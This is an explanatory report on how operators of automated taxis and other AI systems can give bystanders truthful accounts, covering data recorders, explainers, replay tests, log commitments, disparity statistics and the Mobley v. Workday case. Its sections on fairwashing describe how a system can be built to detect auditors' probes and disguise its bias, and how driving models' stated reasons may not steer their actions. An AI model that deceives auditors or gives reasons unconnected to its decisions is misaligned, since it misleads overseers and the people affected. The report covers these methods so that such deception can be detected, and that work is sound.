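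According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN working group's guidance says that data recorders in automated vehicles must log when the automated system turns on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back on an emergency response. The recorders must also store continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around the time of a trigger such as a collision. The group had moved this guidance into the annexes of the draft regulation by May 2026, according to the same website.

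A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. That would cover the three seconds that mattered at Mill Street, if a near miss counted as a trigger. In March 2026 the working group was still trying to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety. Like the EU's vehicle laws, the UN regulations give a pedestrian no right to the data.

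In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for a recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder stores what the robot sensed, what it decided and how it moved, and is meant to help investigators with near misses as well as accidents. They also suggest that a robot could use the data to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?"

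The draft requires the recorder to store the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot. These details would be very useful to a bystander, but she cannot read the recorder, so they would also have to appear on the outside of the robot or on a public website.

Most of the data that would explain an event is optional, including camera images, the robot's version number, and its decisions and the reasons for them. A record containing little more than the time could therefore comply. Winfield and colleagues also want data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. They acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer questions. A separate explainer that reads a copy of the data should avoid the problem.

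IEEE 7001, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2021, is the standard that most clearly includes the public. It defines five levels of transparency, from minimal to stringent, for each of several groups. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, these groups include users, investigators, expert advisers in legal cases, and members of the public who want to know how AI systems work. An earlier draft of the standard explicitly grouped bystanders with the general public.

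General information about how a taxi works would not explain why one drove past the woman. An operator could choose a high level of transparency for the public, but IEEE's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### How long should the operator keep the data?

When researchers were first discussing ethical black boxes, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that they still had to work out what to record, over what period and how to protect privacy. The 2022 draft specifies the format, but the period covered depends on the storage size. Once the recorder is full, new records replace the oldest ones, so a busy robot overwrites its old records sooner than an idle one.

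The log takes much less storage than the video. If a taxi's cameras produce 25 megabits of compressed video a second and its log takes up 0.4 megabits a second, a 12-hour day produces about 135 gigabytes of video and 2 gigabytes of log. The operator could keep 90 days of log in the same space as a day and a half of video.

The log is also less intrusive than video because it contains no faces, but it is not anonymous. If it shows a wheelchair user at the same crossing at 5.42 every weekday, anyone who knows the street could probably work out who she is. Video exposes everyone the taxi passes, and the longer an operator keeps it, the more likely it is to be leaked, viewed by a prying employee or demanded by the police.

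Deleting everything after a few days would protect those people but leave no records for anyone who complains late. Some people will be too shaken to complain at once, and others will need help to do it. An operator could measure how long people take to complain and keep records long enough for 95% of them. Until it has that evidence, 30 days for video and 90 days for the log would be a reasonable guess. The operator could also encrypt the video and let staff open it only for a recorded complaint or safety investigation.

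A regulator should probably set the minimum period. An operator benefits from deleting embarrassing recordings early, even if privacy is the reason it gives.

### How software turns a log into an explanation

The driving commentary project by Omeiza and colleagues, which recorded an instructor in London, also built a simple explainer. It works as follows:

1. For each video frame, annotators record the most important road user in the car's own lane, the oncoming lane and the neighbouring lane, the state of any traffic light, and the car's next planned manoeuvre.
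2. From these facts, the researchers train a set of decision trees, which work like flow charts, to predict whether the car will stop, move, or change lanes to the left or right.
3. For a new scene, the explainer takes the trees that predicted the winning action and picks the one that best represents them. It then traces the conditions that led that tree to its answer.
4. It estimates how much each fact contributed to the prediction, and keeps the most important fact along with any others that come close.
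5. It converts the result into a sentence, for example that the light is not green and so the car stops.

To generate a counterfactual explanation, the explainer goes back up the tree to the nearest branch that leads to a different action and reports what would have to be true for the car to take that action. The user can hold some facts constant, such as the planned route.

The trees predicted the right action in 75% of the test frames. Random sampling may have put very similar frames in both the training and test sets, so accuracy on unfamiliar streets could be lower. Twenty people with UK driving licences then rated explanations of 12 short clips. On average, 14 of them rated an explanation of a stop as fully correct, but only two or three gave that rating to an explanation of a change to the right-hand lane.

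This kind of explainer can give a fluent explanation of something that did not happen. In one case, the car was changing lanes to the right, but the trees predicted that it would go straight on, and the explainer attributed this to a green light. The explainer's measured uncertainty was high in that case, but it was not a dependable warning, because for two of the four actions the more certain explanations matched the researchers' own less closely than the uncertain ones did.

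An operator with a log can check what the car did. It would still have to be careful when explaining why, because these trees learn which conditions usually accompany braking and have no access to the planner's calculations.

Simulation tests causes more directly. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas, 2023) describes CEMA, a system that simulates alternative versions of a scene to find what caused the car's decision. People rated its explanations as highly as good ones written by other participants. The operator used the same idea when it reran the event with a standing adult in place of the woman.

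*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a newer system in which a language model chooses the experiments to run in a driving simulator. The model can add or remove a vehicle, or make one behave differently. It runs up to ten rounds of these tests and then writes an explanation. In one scene, a car moved to the left as another vehicle merged in front of it. When the model removed the merging vehicle, the car stayed in its lane, which identified that vehicle as the cause.

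The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenes. On a five-point scale for correctness, its explanations scored 0.23 to 0.64 points higher than those the same models wrote without the simulator. The highest average score was 4.23.

These scores probably overstate the system's performance. Another language model marked the explanations, and the averages use the best-scoring explanation from each set of rounds, which an operator could not identify in advance. The explanations also did not consistently help the marking model predict the car's next action. It was correct 53% of the time with no explanation, and between 45% and 73% of the time with one from AXIS.

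Some driving models now write out their reasons before they choose a path, which may make a separate explainer unnecessary. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether four such models act on those reasons. They kept the camera images the same and rewrote the text, for instance changing a decision to stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the way was clear. They compared the result with a paraphrase that kept the meaning, to account for the effect of rewording alone.

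Changing the meaning of the text had some effect on Alpamayo-1.5, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, but it moved the path at most 19% as far as blanking out the cameras did. Removing the text affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the cars went the way the text said they would. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The test may slightly undercount matches for small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left around an obstacle may have returned to its original line by the end of the path. AutoVLA's text usually described the path correctly, but rewriting the text changed the path very little, so the stated reason may not have steered the car.

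Many explanation models have a similar weakness. Omeiza and colleagues point out that the training data often consists of driving videos with reasons added by people who watched them. A model trained on those reasons learns to imitate onlookers' guesses about why the vehicle acted as it did.

To answer a complaint, the operator should therefore take the facts from the log and test the suspected cause with replays. A language model can help put the findings into plain words, as long as an employee checks its text against the evidence. The operator should save any reasons the driving model wrote at the time, but should send them to the woman as the explanation only if the replays support them.

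### One request from start to finish

California requires operators to give passengers and emergency officials a line to remote staff, but it has no such rule for pedestrians. Published data doesn't help pedestrians much either, because the companies claim confidentiality for much of what they report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Abdelhalim had only monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles.

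A bystander could complain in several ways.

| Channel | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large number on the car | Identifies the exact vehicle | Hard to read while getting out of the way, in the dark or with poor sight |
| Phone line, with a text option | Immediate, and needs no account | The caller has to know which company runs the car |
| Regulator's portal | Covers every company and keeps an independent record | The company may delete the data before the complaint reaches it |

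The best arrangement would combine all three. The portal could forward each complaint at once to every operator with cars in the area. A vehicle number would speed up the search, but people should be able to complain without one.

Suppose the woman phones at 6 pm, 18 minutes after the near miss. She knows the crossing and the approximate time but did not see the taxi's number. The employee gives her a reference number and stops the deletion of data from every taxi that used the crossing between 5.30 and 6 pm. The employee does this before anyone checks who she is, because saving a recording does not reveal it to her.

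If 30 of the operator's taxis use the crossing every hour, staff now have 15 recordings to search. They can start with the taxis that logged a pedestrian, but they must not rule out the others, since a taxi that failed to detect her would have logged nothing. Watching one minute of each recording would take 15 minutes.

Next, staff check that she was there. They ask her to describe her wheelchair, her clothes and what happened, and they compare her answers with the recording. A passport would not prove that she was at the crossing, and facial recognition would mean collecting even more sensitive data. Another witness could give the same description, but would learn little from a written account beyond what they had already seen. Before releasing any video, staff should make a stronger check, such as a video call to compare her with the person in the recording.

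Other people's faces and number plates in the video also need blurring. Software can do most of this, but it has to detect people before it can blur them. If it has the same weakness as the pedestrian detectors in published tests, it will miss children more often than adults. An employee should therefore check the result, which is manageable because a 14-second clip at ten frames a second has only 140 frames.

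The woman should get a written acknowledgement the same day and a reply within two weeks, in a format she can use. If the operator needs longer for replays, it could take up to a month, the normal limit for answering a request for personal data under EU law. If staff cannot find the event, they should tell her which times and vehicles they searched and invite her to add details, rather than conclude that it did not happen.

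If she disagrees, a second employee should look at the original recording and log. This employee must not have written the first reply, and must be able to order new replays and change the findings. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to the independent reviewer and then to the regulator. The operator should keep the evidence until the last deadline for an appeal has passed.

It should also keep a short record of every complaint, including those it rejected, with the place, type of event and outcome. With a searchable list of these records, staff would have noticed that the woman's complaint was the third of its kind.

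A refused passenger's inquiry would be simpler to answer, because her account identifies her and the log already contains her booking request. Staff would not have to search or blur video.

### How much work would this be?

Waymo completed 13,790,147 trips in California over the 29 months that Abdelhalim studied. Nobody has published how often people would ask for an account, but assuming one request per 1,000 trips, Waymo would have received about 13,800 requests. At an assumed 20 minutes each, answering them would have taken about 4,600 hours, or one full-time job over the whole period.

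The table shows how the total changes with both assumptions. It counts a full-time job as 1,900 hours a year.

| Assumed rate of requests | 20 minutes each | 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 trips | 460 hours (0.1 jobs) | 2,800 hours (0.6 jobs) |
| 1 per 1,000 trips | 4,600 hours (1 job) | 27,600 hours (6 jobs) |
| 1 per 100 trips | 46,000 hours (10 jobs) | 276,000 hours (60 jobs) |

Twenty minutes is realistic for a passenger's question about a fare or a route, but too short for the woman's complaint, since the search alone could take most of that time. Suppose one request in 20 needed another ten hours for replays, review and a detailed reply. At one request per 1,000 trips, these cases would add about 6,900 hours, more than all the routine work.

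The number of trips is also a poor guide to the number of complaints from bystanders, because bystanders encounter taxis both with and without passengers. At one complaint per 10,000 miles, bystanders would have made about 8,600 requests, in addition to those from passengers. Demand would have been much higher at the end of the period than at the start, because the number of trips grew by an average of 15% a month.

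Even so, the cost per trip is small. One request per 1,000 trips, at 20 minutes each, takes 1.2 seconds of staff time per trip. At $40 an hour, that is just over one cent. In the most expensive case in the table, where one trip in every 100 leads to a two-hour investigation, the cost is 80 cents per trip. An operator could reasonably object to that figure, but an operator with that many investigations would have a bigger problem than the cost of handling them.

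## How can the person asking tell whether the account is true?

The operator has written to the woman at the crossing that its taxi wrongly predicted she would wait, and that it would probably have stopped for a standing adult. She cannot check either statement. The operator recorded the event, ran the replays and wrote the letter, and it may have to pay for whatever it admits. Her letter is fairly easy to believe because it contains facts an operator would rather hide. She would have more reason for doubt if the operator had said the wheelchair made no difference.

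### Four ways an account can be wrong

What the operator tells her may be false for several reasons. The explanation may be unfaithful, giving a plausible reason, such as poor light, that had no effect on the taxi's decision. It may be selective, if the operator ran several sets of replays and mentioned only the one that showed no difference. Somebody may have altered the log. Or the operator may have made an honest mistake, such as examining the wrong taxi's recording.

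An account can be false because somebody altered the log or because of an honest error, and these need different checks. If the log was altered, even an explanation that matches it will describe something that did not happen. An honest error can pass every test for tampering, because nothing was altered.

### Do driving models act on the reasons they give?

When Omeiza and colleagues published their survey in 2021, nearly all available driving datasets lacked the vehicle's internal states, such as the plans it had considered. Explanation models mostly learned from onlookers' guesses. Researchers could judge whether an explanation sounded reasonable, but not whether it matched the vehicle's calculations. Omeiza and colleagues recommended starting with simulators, where the plans are easier to obtain.

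This has partly changed, because an operator's own logs can include predictions and rejected plans. Some newer driving models also produce written reasons for their decisions, but Manalu and colleagues found that the path may depend very little on those reasons.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. The study compared two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model on 200 driving scenes, one trained on annotated examples and the other trained further with rewards for accurate paths. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The further training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

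Foutter and colleagues then trained a model using a second model, called a critic, that checks whether the stated reasons are consistent with the scene, each other and the chosen path. Their measure of faithfulness was 4% higher than with a leading method that rewards agreement between words and actions, and 18% higher than with training on path errors alone. The new model was also 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to edited scenes containing rare events.

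The critic can detect contradictions, but it cannot show what caused a decision. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write perfectly consistent reasons and still choose its path by some other process.

### How to make a biased system look innocent

Some unfaithful explanations are deliberate. Fairwashing means using an explanation to make an unfair system look fair.

Suppose a taxi company's booking software refuses everyone who has registered a wheelchair. An examiner tests it with LIME, a popular method that makes small random changes to a real request and measures how the software's answers change. Many of the altered requests are unrealistic, such as one from a customer aged 34.7 who has taken 2.3 trips. The company adds a filter that detects these requests and accepts or refuses them based on the type of payment card. LIME then attributes the software's decisions to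 the card instead of the wheelchair, even though the software still refuses every real wheelchair user.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built filters of this kind in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. SHAP is another popular method, which divides the credit for a decision among the facts that went into it. The team used data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The disguised classifiers decided purely by race or gender, but the team reported that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race or gender as important in any test case.

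A company can also leave its software unchanged and present a simpler, fairer rule as the explanation. Suppose 50 wheelchair users and 50 other people request rides, and the software refuses 30 of the wheelchair users and 10 of the others. The company claims that it refuses long trips late at night. That rule would have refused only 25 of those 30 wheelchair users, but all 10 of the others and 5 more. It matches 90 of the 100 decisions, but the ten it gets wrong hide half of the bias, reducing the gap in refusal rates from 40 percentage points to 20.

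In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They applied it to a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year and gave men a favourable prediction more often than women. The best substitute matched 90.8% of the model's decisions, but its gap between men and women was 5.8 percentage points, compared with 13 for the model.

They also simulated individual complaints from 2,634 women whom the model had rejected. For each woman, the search found a rule that also rejected her but showed no gender gap among similar people. A person who receives only one explanation therefore has very little protection against being misled. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that a misleading rule can also explain away new decisions it was not built for, which makes it harder to detect.

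A newer attack needs no access to the model's workings. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, took a list of people ranked by a model's scores and repeatedly swapped neighbours from different groups. Someone who controlled only the company's reporting system could do this before an auditor saw the results. On a diabetes dataset of 520 patients, the attack reduced the gap between women's and men's rates of positive predictions from 47 percentage points to about one, and the importance that SHAP assigned to gender to effectively zero.

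The attack was less successful than it appears from those figures. In the same run, a measure comparing the two groups' error rates moved from 0.03 to −0.26, where zero is ideal, so an auditor who checked both measures might have become suspicious. On a credit dataset where the original gap was only six points, five of the six versions of the attack widened it. People could also expose the swaps by comparing the decisions they received with those in the company's report.

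Defences are improving too. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected hidden bias substantially better than the original methods. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that a score called AXE was always higher for the correct explanation than for the manipulated ones. However, both papers tested their defences on the kind of attack Slack and colleagues published years earlier, and a company that wanted to cheat would probably use a newer one.

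*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, argues that no method of explaining a finished model from outside can certify that the model decides fairly. According to the survey, observing a system's decisions does not reveal what caused them without further assumptions about causes. This is a good reason to prefer tests that change something and observe the result.

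### A true explanation can still mislead

Selective accounts are harder to expose because nothing in them is false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose loan application fails. The lender tells her that she would have succeeded if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. That is true, but the lender doesn't tell her that she would also have succeeded if she had identified as male.

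Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch this. In one test, the lender claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest facts, while secretly avoiding any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the lender's code and its stated method. The auditor found nothing wrong when checking ten cases, but when checking 100, found eight that had a better explanation.

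Chance made the problem worse, because the software that generated the explanations gave different results with each new random starting point. In 25 of 100 comparisons, explanations that avoided the sensitive facts changed fewer facts on average than unrestricted ones. An auditor who relied on that measure might have concluded that the lender was doing especially well.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend using standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect selection afterwards. For near misses, a regulator could require the same set of replays every time, including one with a standing adult, and make the operator report them all. The person complaining could also choose one fact to change in a replay, since the operator could not prepare for her choice.

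### Some groups get worse explanations

An explanation method can be accurate on average and still do badly for the people most likely to need it. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four methods that explain a complicated model by imitating it with a simpler one. Using data about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending, they measured how well the simpler model matched the original for people of different races or sexes.

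The match differed between groups by as much as 7% on average, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% worse than the overall average. Giving more weight to poorly served groups during training reduced the gaps in some cases but did not remove them. In a simulation, larger gaps could lead people who relied on the explanations to make less accurate decisions about some groups than others.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models. It covers six explanation methods and five fairly old models, including GPT-2. Every method could produce explanations that differed significantly in quality by gender, even for models trained only on unbiased data, so the methods themselves seem mainly responsible.

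Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for wheelchair users and driving software, but a high overall accuracy figure would not rule out frequent errors about them. If wheelchair users were one in 100 pedestrians a taxi met, an explainer could be wrong about all of them and still be right 99% of the time. An operator that uses an explainer should publish the explainer's accuracy separately for people with mobility aids.

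### Which checks are available?

Each of the checks below can settle a different part of the dispute.

| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with one fact changed | Whether that fact changed the software's decision in this scene | Whether the log is genuine | Developers test in simulation, but no operator seems to offer replays to people who complain |
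| Commitment to logs and software versions | That nobody has changed them since a certain time | Whether they were accurate to begin with | An established technique, but it is unclear whether any taxi operator lodges commitments with an outsider |
| Cryptographic proof of an explanation | That the stated method and model produced it | Whether the method finds the real cause | Apparently only in research prototypes |
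| Independent inspection | Whether the account fits the evidence | Anything the operator withheld | After serious crashes, but rarely if ever after near misses |

### Replaying the scene

A replay can test the claim that the wheelchair made no difference. In the operator's replays, the taxi stopped 94 times out of 100 for a standing adult and 23 times out of 100 for a wheelchair user. If both sets used the same 100 small variations in position and speed, then changing the pedestrian changed the result in at least 71 of them, and the claim is false for that software in that scene.

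Showing that the claim is true takes more work. Suppose the taxi had stopped 94 times for the adult and 90 times for the wheelchair user. If each replay is treated as an independent trial, this result would be consistent with no difference, but also with a real gap of up to about 11 percentage points. To estimate the gap to within two points either way, the operator would need about 1,400 replays of each kind. A statement that staff "found no difference" therefore means little without the number of replays.

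The replays also have to be realistic. The operator must use the software and map versions from that day, and should first replay the scene unchanged. If the simulated taxi stops where the real one drove on, something is wrong with the simulation. This check could also expose software that behaves better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

Changing only one fact is difficult. A wheelchair affects a person's height, outline, shadow and way of moving, so all of these have to change too. Manalu and colleagues faced a similar problem when they removed objects such as vehicles from camera images. They asked five people to rate three editing tools, and the best averaged 4.61 out of 5. Even with that tool, they had to reject scenes in which a clue remained, such as the red glow from an erased car's tail lights. If the taxi also uses lidar and radar, the operator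 has to make matching changes to that data.

The operator should also replace the woman with a different wheelchair user. If that alone makes the taxi stop much more often, the editing may have caused the change.

Finally, the replay should measure whether the taxi starts to brake and ignore what happens afterwards. The woman stopped because the taxi kept coming. Once the simulated taxi brakes, her recorded movements no longer show what she would have done.

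Running 200 replays of ten seconds each takes little computing, since they add up to about 33 minutes of simulated driving. Most of the work is for staff, who have to prepare and check the edits.

### Proving that nobody changed the log

A replay of a false log gives a false answer. To guard against this, the operator can use software to calculate a short code from each log soon after the taxi records it, and send the code to a regulator. Changing even one number in the log would produce a different code. If the operator includes a secret random value in the calculation, the regulator learns nothing about the log or the people in it from the code alone.

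This takes very little storage. With one 32-byte code a minute, a taxi working 12 hours a day would produce about 23 kilobytes of codes a day, and a fleet of 1,000 would produce about 23 megabytes. The operator could commit to each software version in the same way, which would stop it from quietly running the replays on a corrected version.

The operator has to commit to the log before anyone complains, because otherwise it could alter the log first and commit to the altered version. A commitment cannot correct a sensor that failed to detect the woman, or stop the operator from deleting the log. But if the regulator has a code for 5.42 pm and the operator cannot produce the matching data, the operator has to explain why.

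The woman could not use the code to check her own video clip. Blurring other people's faces changes the data, so the clip would no longer match the code. Someone with access to the original would have to confirm that the operator had changed only the faces.

### Proving where an explanation came from

A company might use one model to make decisions and a fairer-looking one to explain them. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this. The company first commits to its model, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation. The proof lets the recipient verify that the company correctly applied a version of the explanation method LIME to the committed model, without revealing the model.

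With standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was 13 kilobytes, so a rejected applicant could in principle check one on a phone.

These tests used tiny models. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features, so fewer than 1,000 adjustable numbers, while a modern driving model can have billions. The method might suit a simple credit or booking model long before it could handle the taxi's driving software.

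A valid proof can also accompany a misleading explanation. If a company has trained its model to fool LIME, the proof will confirm that LIME ran correctly even though its explanation is misleading. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest a further proof of how the company trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used kind of decision-tree model. The proof shows that a model came from a particular dataset and training procedure without revealing the data, but not that the data were fair.

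### Asking somebody independent to look

Few people who complain will want to check a cryptographic proof. Most would probably prefer a competent inspector, not chosen by the operator, to examine the evidence and tell them whether the account is right. The inspector would need the original log, the software and the power to order new replays. Confidentiality need not prevent this, since EU courts and data protection authorities can already examine trade secrets in disputes over explanations.

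An inspector is also the best protection against unintentional errors. A person can notice problems that a cryptographic check would miss, such as the wheelchair in the recording being the wrong colour or the camera's clock running two seconds ahead of the planner's.

Full inspections are expensive, but an inspector doesn't have to examine every account. Suppose she picks one in 20 at random. If an operator falsified 50 accounts in a year, she would have a 92% chance of inspecting at least one of them. If it falsified only one, her chance would be 5%, so anyone with a serious complaint should also be able to request an inspection.

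Investigators already examine vehicle data after some serious crashes. Omeiza and colleagues report that the US National Transportation Safety Board has called for better event recording in automated vehicles. They would let authorities impose sanctions "in real-time" on operators that fail to meet requirements for explanations. Immediate sanctions seem too hasty when an account is disputed, because somebody has to check the account first. An immediate fine would be easier to justify when an operator cannot produce a log it has committed to.

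Without an inspector, the woman can still compare the letter with what she remembers and with anything a witness saw or filmed. The passenger may be especially helpful, because the taxi gave them a short explanation straight after the event, before anyone at the company knew there would be a complaint. If the passenger was told that the cause was a wrong prediction, but the letter gives the cause as a faulty sensor, the operator should have to explain the difference.

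## How is discrimination shown across many cases, and who then has to answer for it?

Suppose an inspector confirms everything an operator has told another wheelchair user about a near miss. The taxi detected a person with only 35% confidence, and it ignores detections below 40%. The log is genuine, and the taxi stops when the event is replayed with higher confidence. Low confidence did cause the near miss, but one event cannot show whether the taxis generally detect wheelchair users with lower confidence than other people.

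An honest explanation can therefore unintentionally hide discrimination. If low confidence stops the taxis from yielding to 5% of people on foot and 12% of people in wheelchairs, all of them could receive the same accurate letter. Someone would have to compare how often each group received it to notice the disparity. In a 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues found that explanations based on group statistics were rare in driving research.

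### Counting a fleet's failures

Suppose that over three months a taxi fleet has 400 encounters with wheelchair users who have the right of way at a crossing, and 40,000 with other pedestrians. The taxis yield to the wheelchair users 352 times (88%) and to the other pedestrians 38,000 times (95%), a gap of 7 percentage points.

Chance alone could produce some gap. The usual check starts with the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if the fleet repeated the three months many times:

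standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 400 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 40,000) ≈ 0.0163

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 3.8 to 10.2 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 encounters, so data on more pedestrians without wheelchairs would barely narrow the interval.

A smaller fleet might yield in 35 of 40 encounters with wheelchair users. Its gap is slightly larger, at 7.5 points, but the interval runs from about −2.8 to 17.8. The operator could truthfully say it had found no statistically significant difference, although the real gap might be as large as 17 points.

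The formula assumes that the encounters are independent. If the 400 encounters involved only 40 people, each using the same crossing ten times, the true uncertainty would probably be greater. The count also includes only people the taxis detected. If they had driven past another 30 wheelchair users without detecting them, the real yield rate would be 352 out of 430, or 82%.

US regulators have a simpler test for hiring, the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978. It treats a selection procedure as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The fleet passes this test because its taxis yield to 88% of wheelchair users and 95% of other people, a ratio of 0.93. Yet the taxis fail to yield to wheelchair users 2.4 times as often as to other people (12% against 5%). The fleet would still pass if its taxis yielded to only 76% of wheelchair users, although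 they would then fail to yield to them almost five times as often as to other people.

The rule works better for hiring, where most applicants are rejected. When nearly everyone gets the good outcome, a ratio of success rates hides large differences in failure rates, so for a safety failure an operator should compare failure rates. Even in hiring it is only a rule of thumb, and smaller differences can matter under the guidelines that contain it.

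### What else could explain the gap?

Wheelchair users may cross in different places from other people. Suppose parked vehicles block the taxis' view of some crossings near a hospital.

| | Wheelchair users | Other pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crossings | 213 of 220 (97%) | 34,920 of 36,000 (97%) |
| Difficult crossings | 139 of 180 (77%) | 3,080 of 4,000 (77%) |
| All crossings | 352 of 400 (88%) | 38,000 of 40,000 (95%) |

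The taxis now treat both groups alike at each kind of crossing. The overall gap arises because 45% of encounters with wheelchair users, but only 10% of other encounters, happen at the kind of crossing where the taxis perform badly.

This means the developer should work on blocked views rather than wheelchairs. The operator may still be answerable, because it chose to send taxis through those crossings. Unless the operator can justify that choice, the result could be indirect discrimination.

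Analysts can also adjust for too much. It makes sense to adjust for things the company does not control, such as rain or traffic, but adjusting for the software's own judgements can hide the disparity they cause. For example, the gap might disappear if analysts compared only encounters in which the taxi's detection confidence was equally low, because low confidence could be how the software disadvantages wheelchair users.

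### Learning who belongs to a group

Counting failures by group requires knowing who is in each group, but an operator does not need a register of disabled people. Staff could watch a random sample of recordings, note whether each pedestrian used a visible mobility aid and whether the taxi yielded, and keep only the totals. This method would miss deaf people and many people with poor sight, and it would be unreliable for race, which staff would have to guess from the recordings.

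Staged tests avoid the problem because the participants volunteer. If ten wheelchair users made 40 crossings each, they would provide 400 encounters, though ten people cannot represent every kind of wheelchair or way of moving.

Passengers can answer a voluntary question about disability or race. A separate organisation could hold their answers, match them to the operator's records of refusals and waits, and return only group totals. The court in a hiring case against the software company Workday used a similar arrangement to protect commercial secrets. According to HR Dive, Workday had to give an outside administrator a list of employers that used its AI features, and the administrator would check which applicants could join the case.

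Another method uses a coin toss to hide each person's answer. Passengers who toss heads answer truthfully, and those who toss tails give a random yes or no. Nobody can tell whether any single answer was truthful or random, but analysts can subtract the random part from the total. This works badly for small groups. If 1% of 10,000 passengers use wheelchairs, the estimate has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the group's actual share.

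Sometimes analysts have to use a proxy for group membership, such as graduation year for age. Proxies misclassify some people, so each group includes members of the other, which usually makes a real gap look smaller.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1.50 am, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

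In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that anti-discrimination law did not cover it because it only sold software. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers did so with Workday.

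Lin's reasoning relied partly on a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college. The employers who use the tool don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. Apparently, no one would be liable unless the vendor was.

Under this theory, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did play a part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

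Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a bad effect is not the same as intending it. That left the claim of disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. For this claim, a plaintiff has to show a significant disadvantage to a protected group, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disadvantage.

Mobley's long list of rejections helped him at this stage. Lin contrasted it with an earlier case against Uber, in which a man had relied only on his own termination, and the court would not infer a disparity from "a single data point". The woman at the crossing would face the same objection. But 100 rejections of one man are weaker evidence than rejections of 100 different people, since something else about him might explain them all. Mobley's rejections were enough to let the case continue, but he would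 need much more evidence at trial.

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. She reasoned in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that whether the AI system disadvantages older people has the same answer for the whole group. It did not matter at that stage that employers gave the recommendations different weight, or that some employers might show no disparity. Even an applicant whom a human eventually rejected could qualify, if Workday's software had reported the applicant's skills to the employer as a "low" match.

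Lin excluded applicants whom employers had screened only on criteria they chose themselves, because Workday's role would then be no different from a spreadsheet maker's. The ruling was preliminary, and its only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify people who might want to join. Workday had already pointed out that Mobley and the four people supporting his request had received some interviews or job offers.

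### Who has the evidence?

To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need to know the ages, scores and results of many applicants. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from them on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the organisations the plaintiffs had approached instead were telling them to ask Workday.

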